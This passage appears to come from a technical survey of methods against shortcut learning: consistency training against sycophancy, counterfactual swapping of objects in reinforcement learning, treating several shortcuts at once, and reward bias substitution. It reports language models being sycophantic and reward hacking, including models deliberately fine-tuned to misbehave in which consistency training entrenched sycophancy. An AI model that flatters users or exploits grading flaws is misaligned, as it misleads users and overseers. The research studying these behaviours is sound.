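They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on this one kind of cue and measured how much more often it picked a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. On new tasks, the effect of a user's suggestion fell from 23 to 3 percentage points. It fell only to 16 in a control model trained on its own responses to unaltered questions.

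The average effect of eight other biases also fell from 43 to 27 points, compared with 38 for the control. Transfer was weakest for a flawed argument in the prompt (from 67 to 59) and for the order of two answers (from 51 to 49), where there is no added text to ignore. Training on many paraphrases of the suggestion reduced the other biases by 37%, compared with 20% for a single phrasing.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared this output-based method with one that penalizes the squared distance between the model's internal activations for the two prompts, over the text they share at the end. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, given here without any suggested answers from the user.

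| Model | No sycophancy: before | Output training | Activation training | MMLU: before | Output training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
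| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Both methods raised the four Gemma models' scores by 10 to 15 points, usually without lowering their MMLU accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already the least sycophantic, gained much less. Using the model's own responses matters. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini on old responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, it became more sycophantic and its MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4%.

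### When consistency training entrenches a fault

Consistency training spreads the model's behaviour without the cue to prompts that contain it. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven kinds of consistency training on models they had deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave. The table shows the average change in the misbehaviour rate, in percentage points, for the two methods that use pairs of prompts. Each figure comes from 20 runs. Reward hacking here means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded.

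| Trained-in fault | Output training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Both methods greatly reduced reward hacking but made sycophantic models more sycophantic on average. The evidence for this increase is stronger for activation training, which raised sycophancy in 90% of runs, than for output training, which raised it in 65%. Neither method reliably affected the spurious correlation between sentiment and certain topics in restaurant reviews, such as ambiance.

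Africa and Mani attribute the difference from the earlier results to the models' starting points. Irpan and colleagues used models that mostly responded well to clean prompts, while Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so their saved responses were often sycophantic too. This explanation may be incomplete, because one of Africa and Mani's clean prompts only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which gives the model no opinion to agree with.

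The risk seems smaller for instruction-tuned models. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama 3.1 models but had almost no effect on it in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing for it again afterwards.

### Access to distinguishing situations and a correct reward

All these methods need training situations where the proxy fails, and a reward or target that is correct in those situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both as assumptions of their approach.

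In a game, a developer can easily create situations where the proxy fails, for example by moving the coin, but this is much harder if nobody can simulate the situations that matter. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* analyzes the case where training contains no situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. Training is then ambiguous between the two goals, and there are no examples to upweight, so a developer may have to let the agent ask an expert in unfamiliar situations, or build synthetic transitions by swapping parts of recorded states.

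A correct reward can be just as hard to provide, because rewards are often least reliable in unusual situations. Suppose a policy has learned to write long answers, and a developer adds prompts that call for short ones. If the reward model still favours length on those prompts, training on them will strengthen the policy's reliance on length. Consistency training uses the model's saved responses to clean prompts in place of a reward, so people still have to choose prompts on which the model behaves well and filter out bad responses.

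## Counterfactual experience for reinforcement learning

A developer without a simulator may still be able to build distinguishing situations from recorded experience. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) introduced CoDA, a method that swaps objects between recordings. The swaps resemble counterfactual edits of text and images, but the result must also obey the laws of motion.

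### Swapping objects that do not interact

A transition records the state *s*, the action *a*, the next state *s′* and the reward for one time step. Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, so a developer can add artificial transitions without changing the algorithm. CoDA assumes the state divides into known factors, such as the position and velocity of each object.

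In billiards, any ball can hit any other, so a causal model of the whole game links every ball to all the others. In a single time step, however, most balls touch nothing. A local causal model covers only a limited range of states and actions, and contains only the links that matter there. If these links divide the factors and the action into separate components *c*, the transition probability is a product:

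$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{c} P_c(s'_c \mid s_c, a_c)$$

How one component moves then doesn't depend on the others, so its recorded movement remains realistic when the others change. CoDA uses this in five steps:

1. Take two recorded transitions and infer a mask for each, which lists the factors and actions that influence each factor's next state.
2. Use the masks to find a component that is independent of everything else in both transitions.
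3. Copy that component's states before and after the step, and any action that belongs to it, from the second transition into the first.
4. Infer a mask for the new combination, and discard the combination if the component is no longer independent.
5. Compute the reward for the new transition.

Suppose a robot arm moves its gripper over a tabletop with two blocks, each 5 cm wide. The table gives made-up positions in centimetres before and after one time step. Objects count as independent if they are more than 10 cm apart.

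| | Gripper | Red block | Blue block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording 1 | (10, 10) → (12, 10) | (40, 10), at rest | (40, 40), at rest |
| Recording 2 | (60, 60) → (60, 58) | (30, 50) → (31, 50) | (14, 10), at rest |
| Recording 1 with the red block from 2 | (10, 10) → (12, 10) | (30, 50) → (31, 50) | (40, 40), at rest |
| Recording 1 with the blue block from 2 | (10, 10) → (12, 10) | (40, 10), at rest | (14, 10), at rest |

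The first swap is valid because all three objects are still far apart. If the task is to bring the red block to (31, 50), the reward changes from 0 to 1, so CoDA has to recompute it. The second swap is invalid because it puts the blue block only 4 cm from the gripper. The gripper would push the block as it moved, but the copied data show the block at rest.

A swap can also fail because of contact in the original recording. If the gripper had been pushing the red block in recording 2, the block's movement would depend on the push, so CoDA could copy the block only together with the gripper and its action.

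The components must also follow the same laws in both recordings. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one of them icy. A movement recorded on ice is not valid in the other room, even if the mask is the same.

With *n* recordings that all divide into the same *m* components, there are $n^m$ possible combinations. For example, 1,600 collision-free recordings of four objects would give about 6.5 trillion. Each object in a combination behaves as it did in some recording, so the variety comes entirely from new combinations.

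### Results in games and robot simulations

Pitis and colleagues tested CoDA in three settings. In the online setting, where the agent collects its own experience, four shapes bounced around a canvas and the agent had to move between one and four of them to target positions. CoDA made the replay buffer about eight times larger, and agents learned faster with either the simulator's true masks or learned ones, though the true masks always did best. Using the mask-learning network to predict whole transitions worked badly, so it seems easier to learn whether objects interact than to predict exactly what they will do.

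In batch learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset. The table gives success rates on a version of the video game Pong, whose three state factors are the two paddles and the ball. MBPO generates extra transitions with a learned model of the game.

| Recorded transitions | Recorded data only | With MBPO | With equal amount of CoDA data | With three times as much CoDA data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
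| 25,000 | 13.2% | 18.5% | 43.8% | 40.9% |
| 50,000 | 22.8% | 36.6% | 66.6% | 64.4% |
| 100,000 | 63.0% | 66.4% | 77.8% | 82.7% |
| 250,000 | 78.2% | 77.9% | 85.0% | 87.8% |

With 50,000 recorded transitions and as many artificial ones, the agent did about as well as with 100,000 recorded ones. Adding five times as much CoDA data usually worked slightly less well than adding three times as much. One reason may be that CoDA can only add transitions in which some objects do not interact, so contact between objects becomes rarer in the training data.

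In the goal-conditioned experiments, where the policy receives a target as part of its input, a simulated robot arm had to push a block or slide two pucks to given positions. CoDA roughly halved the experience needed compared with a baseline that already used hindsight relabelling, which treats whatever position an object reached as if it had been the target. The masks in these experiments came from a hand-written rule that objects more than 10 cm apart do not interact.

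These experiments measured how quickly agents learn and did not include a deliberate spurious correlation.

### Learning which objects interact

For Pong and the bouncing shapes, Pitis and colleagues trained a transformer to predict each object's next state. A transformer's attention weights determine how much each input counts towards each output. The researchers multiplied these weights across layers and treated any influence below a small threshold as absent. This worked well on the bouncing shapes, but it relies on the transformer using the right inputs. If two objects always move together in the data, the transformer can predict one from the other even if neither affects the other.

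In *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024) found that learned masks can fail when the training data contain spurious correlations. They trained a simulated kitchen robot on demonstrations of two tasks. A sliding cabinet was always open when the robot opened the microwave and always closed when it moved the kettle. In the test, the robot had to open the microwave with the cabinet closed. It failed without augmentation and succeeded only about 20% of the time with CoDA. According to the researchers, CoDA's attention weights had picked up spurious correlations and underestimated the influence of the robot's actions, even on its own arm. CoDA therefore produced physically impossible transitions.

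Their own method, CAIAC, estimates only how much the action influences each object *j*:

$$C^j(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big( P(s'_j \mid s, a) \,\big\|\, P(s'_j \mid s) \big) \Big]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the kettle is out of reach, its predicted next position is the same for every action, so $C^j$ is zero. CAIAC swaps only objects whose $C^j$ is below a threshold in both recordings, and it assumes that objects rarely affect each other. In the cabinet test, CAIAC opened the microwave as reliably as it moved the kettle.

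A harder test used the full set of kitchen demonstrations and put the other objects in random states half the time. The table gives success rates.

| Task | No augmentation | CoDA | CAIAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 7% | 18% | 81% |
| Microwave | 1% | 7% | 75% |
| Slide cabinet | 7% | 10% | 14% |
| Bottom burner | 1% | 1% | 13% |
| Light switch | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Hinge cabinet | 0% | 0% | 0% |

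CAIAC's lead is clear for the kettle, microwave and burner, but within the margin of error for the slide cabinet and the light switch. The researchers suspect that the demonstrations never show the arm performing the harder tasks from its starting position, and swapping objects cannot add arm movements that the demonstrations lack.

CAIAC also skips CoDA's fourth step, because checking a new combination would mean applying the influence estimate to unfamiliar states. It would therefore accept the invalid swap in the example above, where the blue block lands next to the gripper. Armengol Urpí and colleagues tolerate a small share of such errors, which is reasonable in a kitchen where objects rarely touch but less so on a crowded table.

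A more recent approach estimates what would happen if an object were absent. In *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025) train a prediction model on recordings that contain different sets of objects. They then compare how likely the model rates an object's observed movement with and without another object present. If removing the other object makes the movement much less likely, they conclude that the two objects interacted. In several simulations, this method identified interactions more accurately than earlier ones. Chuck and colleagues used it to select recordings in which the agent had affected the target object, which made learning up to four times as efficient. They did not use it for swaps, though better masks should help there too.

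### Choosing which combinations to create

Random swaps break a correlation between two objects but do not make rare positions more common. Suppose two blocks are both on the left in 90% of recordings and both on the right in the other 10%. After random swaps, they are on opposite sides in 18% of cases, but both on the right in only 1%. Combinations of rare positions become even rarer as the number of objects grows.

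*MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by choosing the combinations first and then predicting what happens next. Its model predicts each factor from only its parents, the factors and actions that influence it, so it can handle a new combination of objects as long as each set of parents resembles something in the recordings. Unlike CoDA, the method also works when one object influences several others, because it doesn't need to split the state into separate pieces.

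In the main test, a simulated robot had to sweep two boxes to the same side of a table with a hook. The recordings only showed it sweeping one box and leaving the other in the middle. The table gives success rates for two algorithms designed for fixed datasets, BCQ and TD3-BC. "Rebalanced" means the researchers made all possible pairs of box positions about equally common.

| Training data | BCQ | TD3-BC |
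|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| MoCoDA | 20.7% | 38.7% |
| MoCoDA, rebalanced | 64.7% | 84.0% |
| MoCoDA, rebalanced, model ignores which factors interact | 15.3% | 26.0% |

Rebalancing more than doubled the success rate, much as group balancing helps a classifier, but the researchers had to know that the positions of the boxes mattered. They also gave the model the correct masks instead of learned ones. In a simpler navigation task, where plain swapping was possible, MoCoDA barely outperformed CoDA. With TD3-BC, the agent took 21.0 steps with MoCoDA, 21.4 with CoDA and 40.0 with the recordings alone.

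### Correlations with a hidden cause

In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) study correlations between state factors. In their driving example, traffic is heavy by day and light at night because of human activity, which the agent cannot observe. A policy that learns this pattern may fail when a special event fills the roads at night. The researchers therefore look for a policy that does well under the worst plausible change in the hidden cause.

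They cannot change the hidden cause itself, so their algorithm, RSC-SAC, approximates the effect with swaps. It picks a factor *i* of the current state $s_t$ at random and replaces it with the value from another recorded state $s_k$, chosen to maximize

$$\frac{\lVert s_t^i - s_k^i \rVert^2}{\sum_{j \neq i} \lVert s_t^j - s_k^j \rVert^2}$$

The best choice is a state that differs greatly in factor *i* but little in everything else. If factor *i* is traffic, a state that differs by 6 in traffic and 2 in brightness scores 36/4 = 9, while one that differs by 8 in both scores 1. A learned model then predicts the next state and the reward. A penalty encourages the model to use few inputs, which should help it drop spurious ones.

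Ding and colleagues built eight driving and robot-arm tasks with spurious correlations and tested each policy both with the correlation intact and with it broken. The table gives rewards relative to ordinary training (SAC) with the correlation intact. In Brightness, daylight is correlated with traffic. In Door, the door's position is correlated with its handle's position.

| Method | Intact, average of eight tasks | Broken, average of eight tasks | Brightness, broken | Door, broken |
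|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| MoCoDA | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| RSC-SAC | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

RSC-SAC kept most of its performance when the correlation no longer held, while methods that add random noise to the state did not. MoCoDA had to use an approximate causal graph and performed badly even when the correlation held, so its result is little evidence of how well it works with correct masks.

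Altering 20% to 70% of the data worked well, altering 1% had no benefit, and altering more than 80% made performance worse in both conditions. Unlike CoDA, RSC-SAC does not check whether the swapped factor is independent of the others, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a swap can break a real causal link. They tested the method only on states described by a few numbers, not on camera images.

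### Changing the action instead of the objects

Another kind of counterfactual keeps the situation and changes what the agent did. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation*, do this with a structural causal model, which writes the next state as

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_{t+1})$$

where *U* stands for everything that the state and action leave out. Suppose a patient's blood pressure rises from 90 to 100 after one unit of a drug, and each unit adds 5 on average. The remaining rise of 5 must come from *U*. Keeping *U* fixed and changing the dose to two units gives a counterfactual blood pressure of 105.

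Lu and colleagues prove that the data determine this answer if *U* is independent of the state and action and the next state always rises (or always falls) with *U*. A patient whose outcome was at the 70th percentile for the dose given would then also be at the 70th percentile for the other dose. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the method earned more reward than six alternatives, especially with little data. On hospital records of 15,656 patients with sepsis, the learned treatment policy scored higher than the doctors', but this score was the algorithm's own estimate of future reward. The researchers say they cannot verify the policy's true effect without a real-world experiment.

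The independence assumption is doubtful in medicine. If doctors give higher doses to patients who look sicker in ways the records omit, the dose will be spuriously correlated with bad outcomes. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) addresses such hidden information by training on the worst transitions compatible with the data. It reports substantially higher success rates than standard training on tasks where the demonstrator knew something the learner did not.

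*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) concludes that recorded data alone cannot determine what would have happened in an individual case. Determining this requires further assumptions, expert knowledge or a simulator. The experiments in *WhatIf* (2026) use a simulator, copying it at chosen moments and running different actions from the same state with the same random seed. But a developer with a simulator can often directly create situations that distinguish the intended goal from a spurious correlate, as in CoinRun.

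### Separating a proxy from the intended goal

Swapping is most promising against proxies when no recorded situation distinguishes the proxy from the goal. An example is the set of mazes where the cheese always lies on a dish. If their shared position varies between recordings, copying the cheese from one recording into another usually puts the cheese and the dish in different places. Each such transition could help to separate "reach the cheese" from "reach the dish".

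This works only if the cheese and the dish are separate factors and the mask treats them as independent. A distance rule like the one for the robot arm would link them because their positions always match. A learned mask could make the same mistake, since the dish's position perfectly predicts the cheese's. Swapping also requires recordings with the cheese in different places. If the cheese is always in the top-left corner, every copied cheese ends up there too.

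The reward is a harder problem. If the agent reaches the dish in a recording and a swap then moves the cheese elsewhere, the correct reward changes from 1 to 0. CoDA's online experiments used the true reward function, but its Pong experiments used a reward predictor trained on the recorded data. In the maze, a predictor trained on the original recordings could learn to reward reaching the dish, because the dish and the cheese explain the recorded rewards equally well. The artificial transitions would then reinforce the proxy. RSC-SAC also learns its reward from data, and favoring fewer inputs gives it no basis for choosing between the cheese and the dish. The same problem could affect *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which learns a causal graph of which factors affect the reward and swaps the others.

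The kitchen and driving experiments show that swaps can make a policy more robust when factors that were correlated in training no longer occur together. They are weaker evidence about goal misgeneralization, because the kitchen robot received its goal as an input and both studies measured success or reward, not what goal a failing agent was pursuing. A robot that cannot open the microwave when the cabinet is closed may just be incompetent in an unfamiliar situation. To test for a proxy goal, researchers would need to check whether the agent still competently reaches the dish when the cheese is elsewhere, and whether training on swapped transitions changes that.

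## What happens when only some shortcuts are treated

The methods so far mostly target one known shortcut at a time. Real data usually contain several, and a developer may know about only some of them. Correcting a model for one shortcut can make it rely more on another.

### Two shortcuts in UrbanCars

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset called UrbanCars to study this problem. Each image shows a car on a background, with another object beside it. The model has to classify the car as urban (such as a sedan) or country (such as a pickup truck). The background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) are both shortcuts. In the training data, each shortcut matches the car's type in 95% of images, independently of the other.

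According to the supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), the training set has 4,000 images of each car type. For each type, both shortcuts (background and object) therefore match the car in about 3,610 images, only the background misleads in 190, only the object in 190, and both in 10.

Li and colleagues gave several methods labels for one shortcut or for both. The table shows accuracy on each kind of test image, calculated from the gaps they report. The average is weighted by each group's share of the training data.

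| Method | Shortcut labels | Average | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Both, for early stopping only | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| SUBG | Background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| SUBG | Object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| SUBG | Both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
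| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| DFR | Background | 97.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| DFR | Object | 97.4% | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| DFR | Both | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |

When only the background is labeled, SUBG keeps 200 images of each combination of car type and background, or 800 in total. The background no longer predicts the car type in these images, but the object still matches the car type 95% of the time. Compared with ERM, accuracy fell by 30 points on images where only the object is misleading, but doubled on images where both shortcuts are misleading, so reporting only worst-group accuracy could hide the drop.

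Labelling both shortcuts prevents this but leaves SUBG with only 80 training images, 10 from each of eight groups. A third shortcut of the same strength would double the number of groups, and all three shortcuts would be expected to mislead in fewer than one image per car type. DFR has the same shortage here because the researchers refitted its last layer on a balanced part of the training set rather than on separate validation data.

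Methods that infer the groups from a first model's errors have a different problem, because the model learns the two shortcuts at different times. After one epoch of ERM, the model's predictions matched the background in 83% of validation images and the object in 61%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. When JTT took its error set from the first epoch, accuracy rose to 87.8% on images with a misleading background but fell to 82.6% on images with a misleading object. With the error set from the second epoch, accuracy was 71.3% for misleading backgrounds and 89.3% for misleading objects. The supplement describes adding a second deliberately biased model to Learning from Failure to fix this, but the modified method did slightly worse than ERM on every kind of misleading image.

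Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, swaps backgrounds and objects between car types. It trains a separate last layer on each kind of edited image and another on the originals. Another classifier weights these layers' outputs for each new image. Accuracy was 90.8% even on images where both shortcuts are misleading. The method uses no shortcut labels in training, but the developer has to know both shortcuts and be able to edit them.

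The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and classifiers use it as a shortcut. Adding the watermark to test images raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points for an ordinary model and by 36 points for one trained on stylized images to reduce its reliance on texture. With 50 test images of cartons, the six-point difference is three images. Text can have the same problem. Joshi and He found that human edits strengthened the link between negation words and contradiction.

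### When one shortcut counteracts another

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Ali Alavi uses a linear model to work out when treating one shortcut harms a group. The core feature points to the correct label with probability *p*. Each shortcut *j* does so with probability $\rho_j$ in training, independently of the other features once the label is given. With unlimited data, logistic regression gives each feature an influence equal to its log-odds of being right, which Alavi calls its salience:

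$$s_c = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad s_j = \ln\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}$$

A developer treats a shortcut by replacing it with a random value in every training example and keeping the label. The shortcut then no longer predicts the label, so its weight drops to zero. If the core feature points the right way, the model classifies an example correctly when the margin *M* is positive:

$$M = s_c + \sum_{\text{untreated, helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{untreated, misleading}} s_j$$

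Suppose the core feature is right 80% of the time, shortcut A 75% and shortcut B 85%. Their saliences are 1.386, 1.099 and 1.735. The table gives the margin for each group.

| Group | Nothing treated | Only A treated | Only B treated | Both treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither misleads | +4.220 | +3.121 | +2.485 | +1.386 |
| A misleads | +2.022 | +3.121 | +0.287 | +1.386 |
| B misleads | +0.750 | −0.349 | +2.485 | +1.386 |
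| Both mislead | −1.448 | −0.349 | +0.287 | +1.386 |

In the group where A helps and B misleads, the core feature and A together outweigh B before treatment. Treating A removes its contribution, so the margin falls from +0.750 to −0.349 and the model gets this group wrong. The worst margin across groups still improves, from −1.448 to −0.349, but the model now gets two groups wrong instead of one. In general, treating a shortcut that helps a group makes the model go from right to wrong on that group if the group's original margin was positive but no larger than the shortcut's salience.

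Treating only B makes the model's predictions correct for every group, because the core feature outweighs A alone. A developer therefore only has to treat enough shortcuts that the core feature outweighs the untreated ones combined. Treating the most salient shortcuts first achieves this with the fewest treatments.

This robustness comes with lower accuracy on data that resemble the training data. Before treatment, no feature outweighs the other two together, so the model predicts the label that at least two of the three features indicate, and it is right about 90% of the time. After B is treated, the model always follows the core feature, and its accuracy falls to 80%.

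Alavi tested the theory on Waterbirds-2S, a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. Treating only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark misleads. Treating only the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background misleads. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when only the background was treated, to 85.8% when only the watermark was treated, and to 98.2% when both were treated.

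The effect was larger for networks that had to tell cats from dogs in images with four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border. Treating a helpful shortcut lowered accuracy by 33 points on average when an untreated shortcut was misleading. The theory predicted the direction of 97.6% of the statistically significant changes. It also predicted no change for groups whose misleading shortcuts had all been treated, but accuracy in these groups fell by 8.5 points on average. Alavi attributes this loss to images where the core feature was unclear and helpful shortcuts had produced the right answer.

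### How many faulty edits a model can tolerate

Edits can themselves mislead the model. If an editor meant to replace a background accidentally turns a landbird into a waterbird but keeps the label "landbird", the example teaches the model that the bird is a less reliable guide. Let δ be the share of training examples with such a fault. The core feature then matches the label with probability

$$p_\delta = p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\delta$$

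The model still gets every group right if the salience calculated from $p_\delta$ exceeds the total salience of the untreated shortcuts, $R_U$. This requires δ to stay below

$$\delta^* = \frac{p-\sigma(R_U)}{2p-1}$$

where σ is the sigmoid function. In the example, after B has been treated, $\sigma(R_U)$ is 0.75 and the tolerance is (0.80 − 0.75)/0.60, or 8.3%. With 5% faulty edits, the core feature's salience is 1.208, still above A's 1.099. With 10%, it is 1.046 and A outweighs it. Treating both shortcuts raises the tolerance to 50%.

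The risk is greater when the core feature and an untreated shortcut both match the label in every original training example. Suppose a developer treats the background in UrbanCars but not the object, and one faulty edit replaces a sedan with a pickup truck but keeps the fire hydrant and the label "urban". A linear model that ignores the background can fit this example only by giving the hydrant more weight than the truck, so it will also classify any other truck beside a hydrant as urban.

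Alavi proves that, under suitable conditions, accepting a single faulty edit can make such a model ignore the core feature entirely if training continues until the model fits every example with the largest possible margin. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one faulty edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. An L2 penalty restored some tolerance to faulty edits. Adding a single genuine example in which the untreated shortcut predicts the wrong label also restores some tolerance.

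Deep networks were also sensitive to faulty edits. On Waterbirds-2S with only the background treated, 5% faulty edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had predicted that training would tolerate up to 10% faulty edits in this case, and lowered the limit to 3% after seeing the result, to account for unequal class sizes. The revised limit fits the data better, but this fit is not an independent test of the theory.

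### PEEL

Alavi turns the theory into a procedure called PEEL, for Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn:

1. Propose several kinds of edit, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply them, and use an automatic checker to reject results that seem to change the core feature.
3. Measure how much each kind of edit changes the model's scores, compared with edits known to be irrelevant.
4. Check a random sample of the accepted edits, and drop any kind with too many faults.
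5. Retrain on the edited data, with a penalty if the model treats an image and its edited copy differently.

The procedure repeats until no remaining edit changes the scores more than irrelevant edits do. Measuring scores instead of counting changed predictions matters when several shortcuts point to the same answer, because changing one may not change the prediction.

The table gives worst-group accuracy. The location is the shortcut in Spawrious, and its two versions pair classes with locations in different ways.

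| Method | Waterbirds-2S | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.5% | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| PEEL, exact edits | 98.2% | 94.0% | 94.1% | – | – | – |
| PEEL, generated edits | 78.9% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% | 46.5% |
| Group DRO | 85.6% | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| DFR | 89.6% | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |

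With exact edits, PEEL beat Group DRO and DFR on all three datasets that allowed them. Exact edits were possible because the images in these datasets consist of separate cut-out objects and backgrounds. PEEL used no group labels, but it had editing tools built for the known shortcuts, which is also a large advantage.

The version with generated edits used AI models to propose and make them. It beat ERM on every dataset except CelebA, but it beat both Group DRO and DFR only on the many-to-many version of Spawrious. Its edits rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted ones changed the type of background. Combining the same automatic proposals with exact editing tools gave worst-group accuracy within a point of PEEL with a hand-written list, so the image editor seems to be the main weakness.

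### Length penalties and overconfidence

A similar problem can arise when a developer corrects a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution: a correction reduces one bias, but the trained policy changes in some other unwanted way. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning and subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde R = R_{\text{RM}} - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tokens}}}{100}$$

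The experiment compared λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. As λ rose from 0 to 8, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only MMLU and length would have thought the training had succeeded.

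Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words. Reward models also tend to give expressions of doubt lower scores. Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models they tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an expression of doubt. However, the TriviaQA result could have a simpler cause, such as the policy leaving out useful reasoning to shorten its answers. The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, so the size of the effect may differ with other models.

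Length is also linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A penalty on length could therefore favour sycophancy, although it had no statistically significant effect in the training experiment.

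### Why benchmark scores can miss the problem

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of answers, but a policy learns from the scores of its own answers. Length and confidence may be related differently in the two sets. Lamparth and colleagues prove that, because of this difference, any score based only on the fixed answers can miss substitution.

A simplified example shows how. Describe each answer by its length, confidence and quality, and suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of all three, although only quality should count. The developer removes the length term, which has weight *a*. For features with variance 1 in the starting policy's answers, the average changes in the trained policy are

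$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho\, a}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{true reward}} = -\frac{\sigma\, a\, w}{\beta}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting policy's answers, σ is the correlation between length and quality, *w* is the weight on quality, and β is the strength of the pull towards the starting policy. In the table, *a*, *w* and β are all 1.

| ρ | σ | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
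|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The four rows differ only in the starting policy. They share the same reward model, correction and benchmark, so their benchmark scores are identical, even if the benchmark contains the true quality of each answer. If the starting policy's long answers tend to be less confident, rewarding length also lowers confidence, so confidence rises when the correction removes that reward. This change does not depend on the reward model's own weight on confidence.

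The proof doesn't mean that benchmark scores are useless. It means that they cannot distinguish these outcomes without information about the policy.

One published length correction estimates how reward rises with length over many prompts and subtracts the effect. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037 on one set of prompts. But a policy learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four of the newer reward models gave higher rewards to shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

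### Testing corrections on the policy's own answers

To see what a correction changes, developers can train one policy with the original reward model and another with the corrected one, then compare their answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the average changes in true quality and in the other spurious features are enough to distinguish the four outcomes. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two starting policies from different model families. Best-of-*N* selection with an unchanged policy is an alternative test that takes less compute.

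This still requires a trustworthy measure of quality and a list of features to track. A correction can pass the test while increasing reliance on an unlisted feature. Averages can also hide a change that greatly raises confidence in some answers and greatly lowers it in others.

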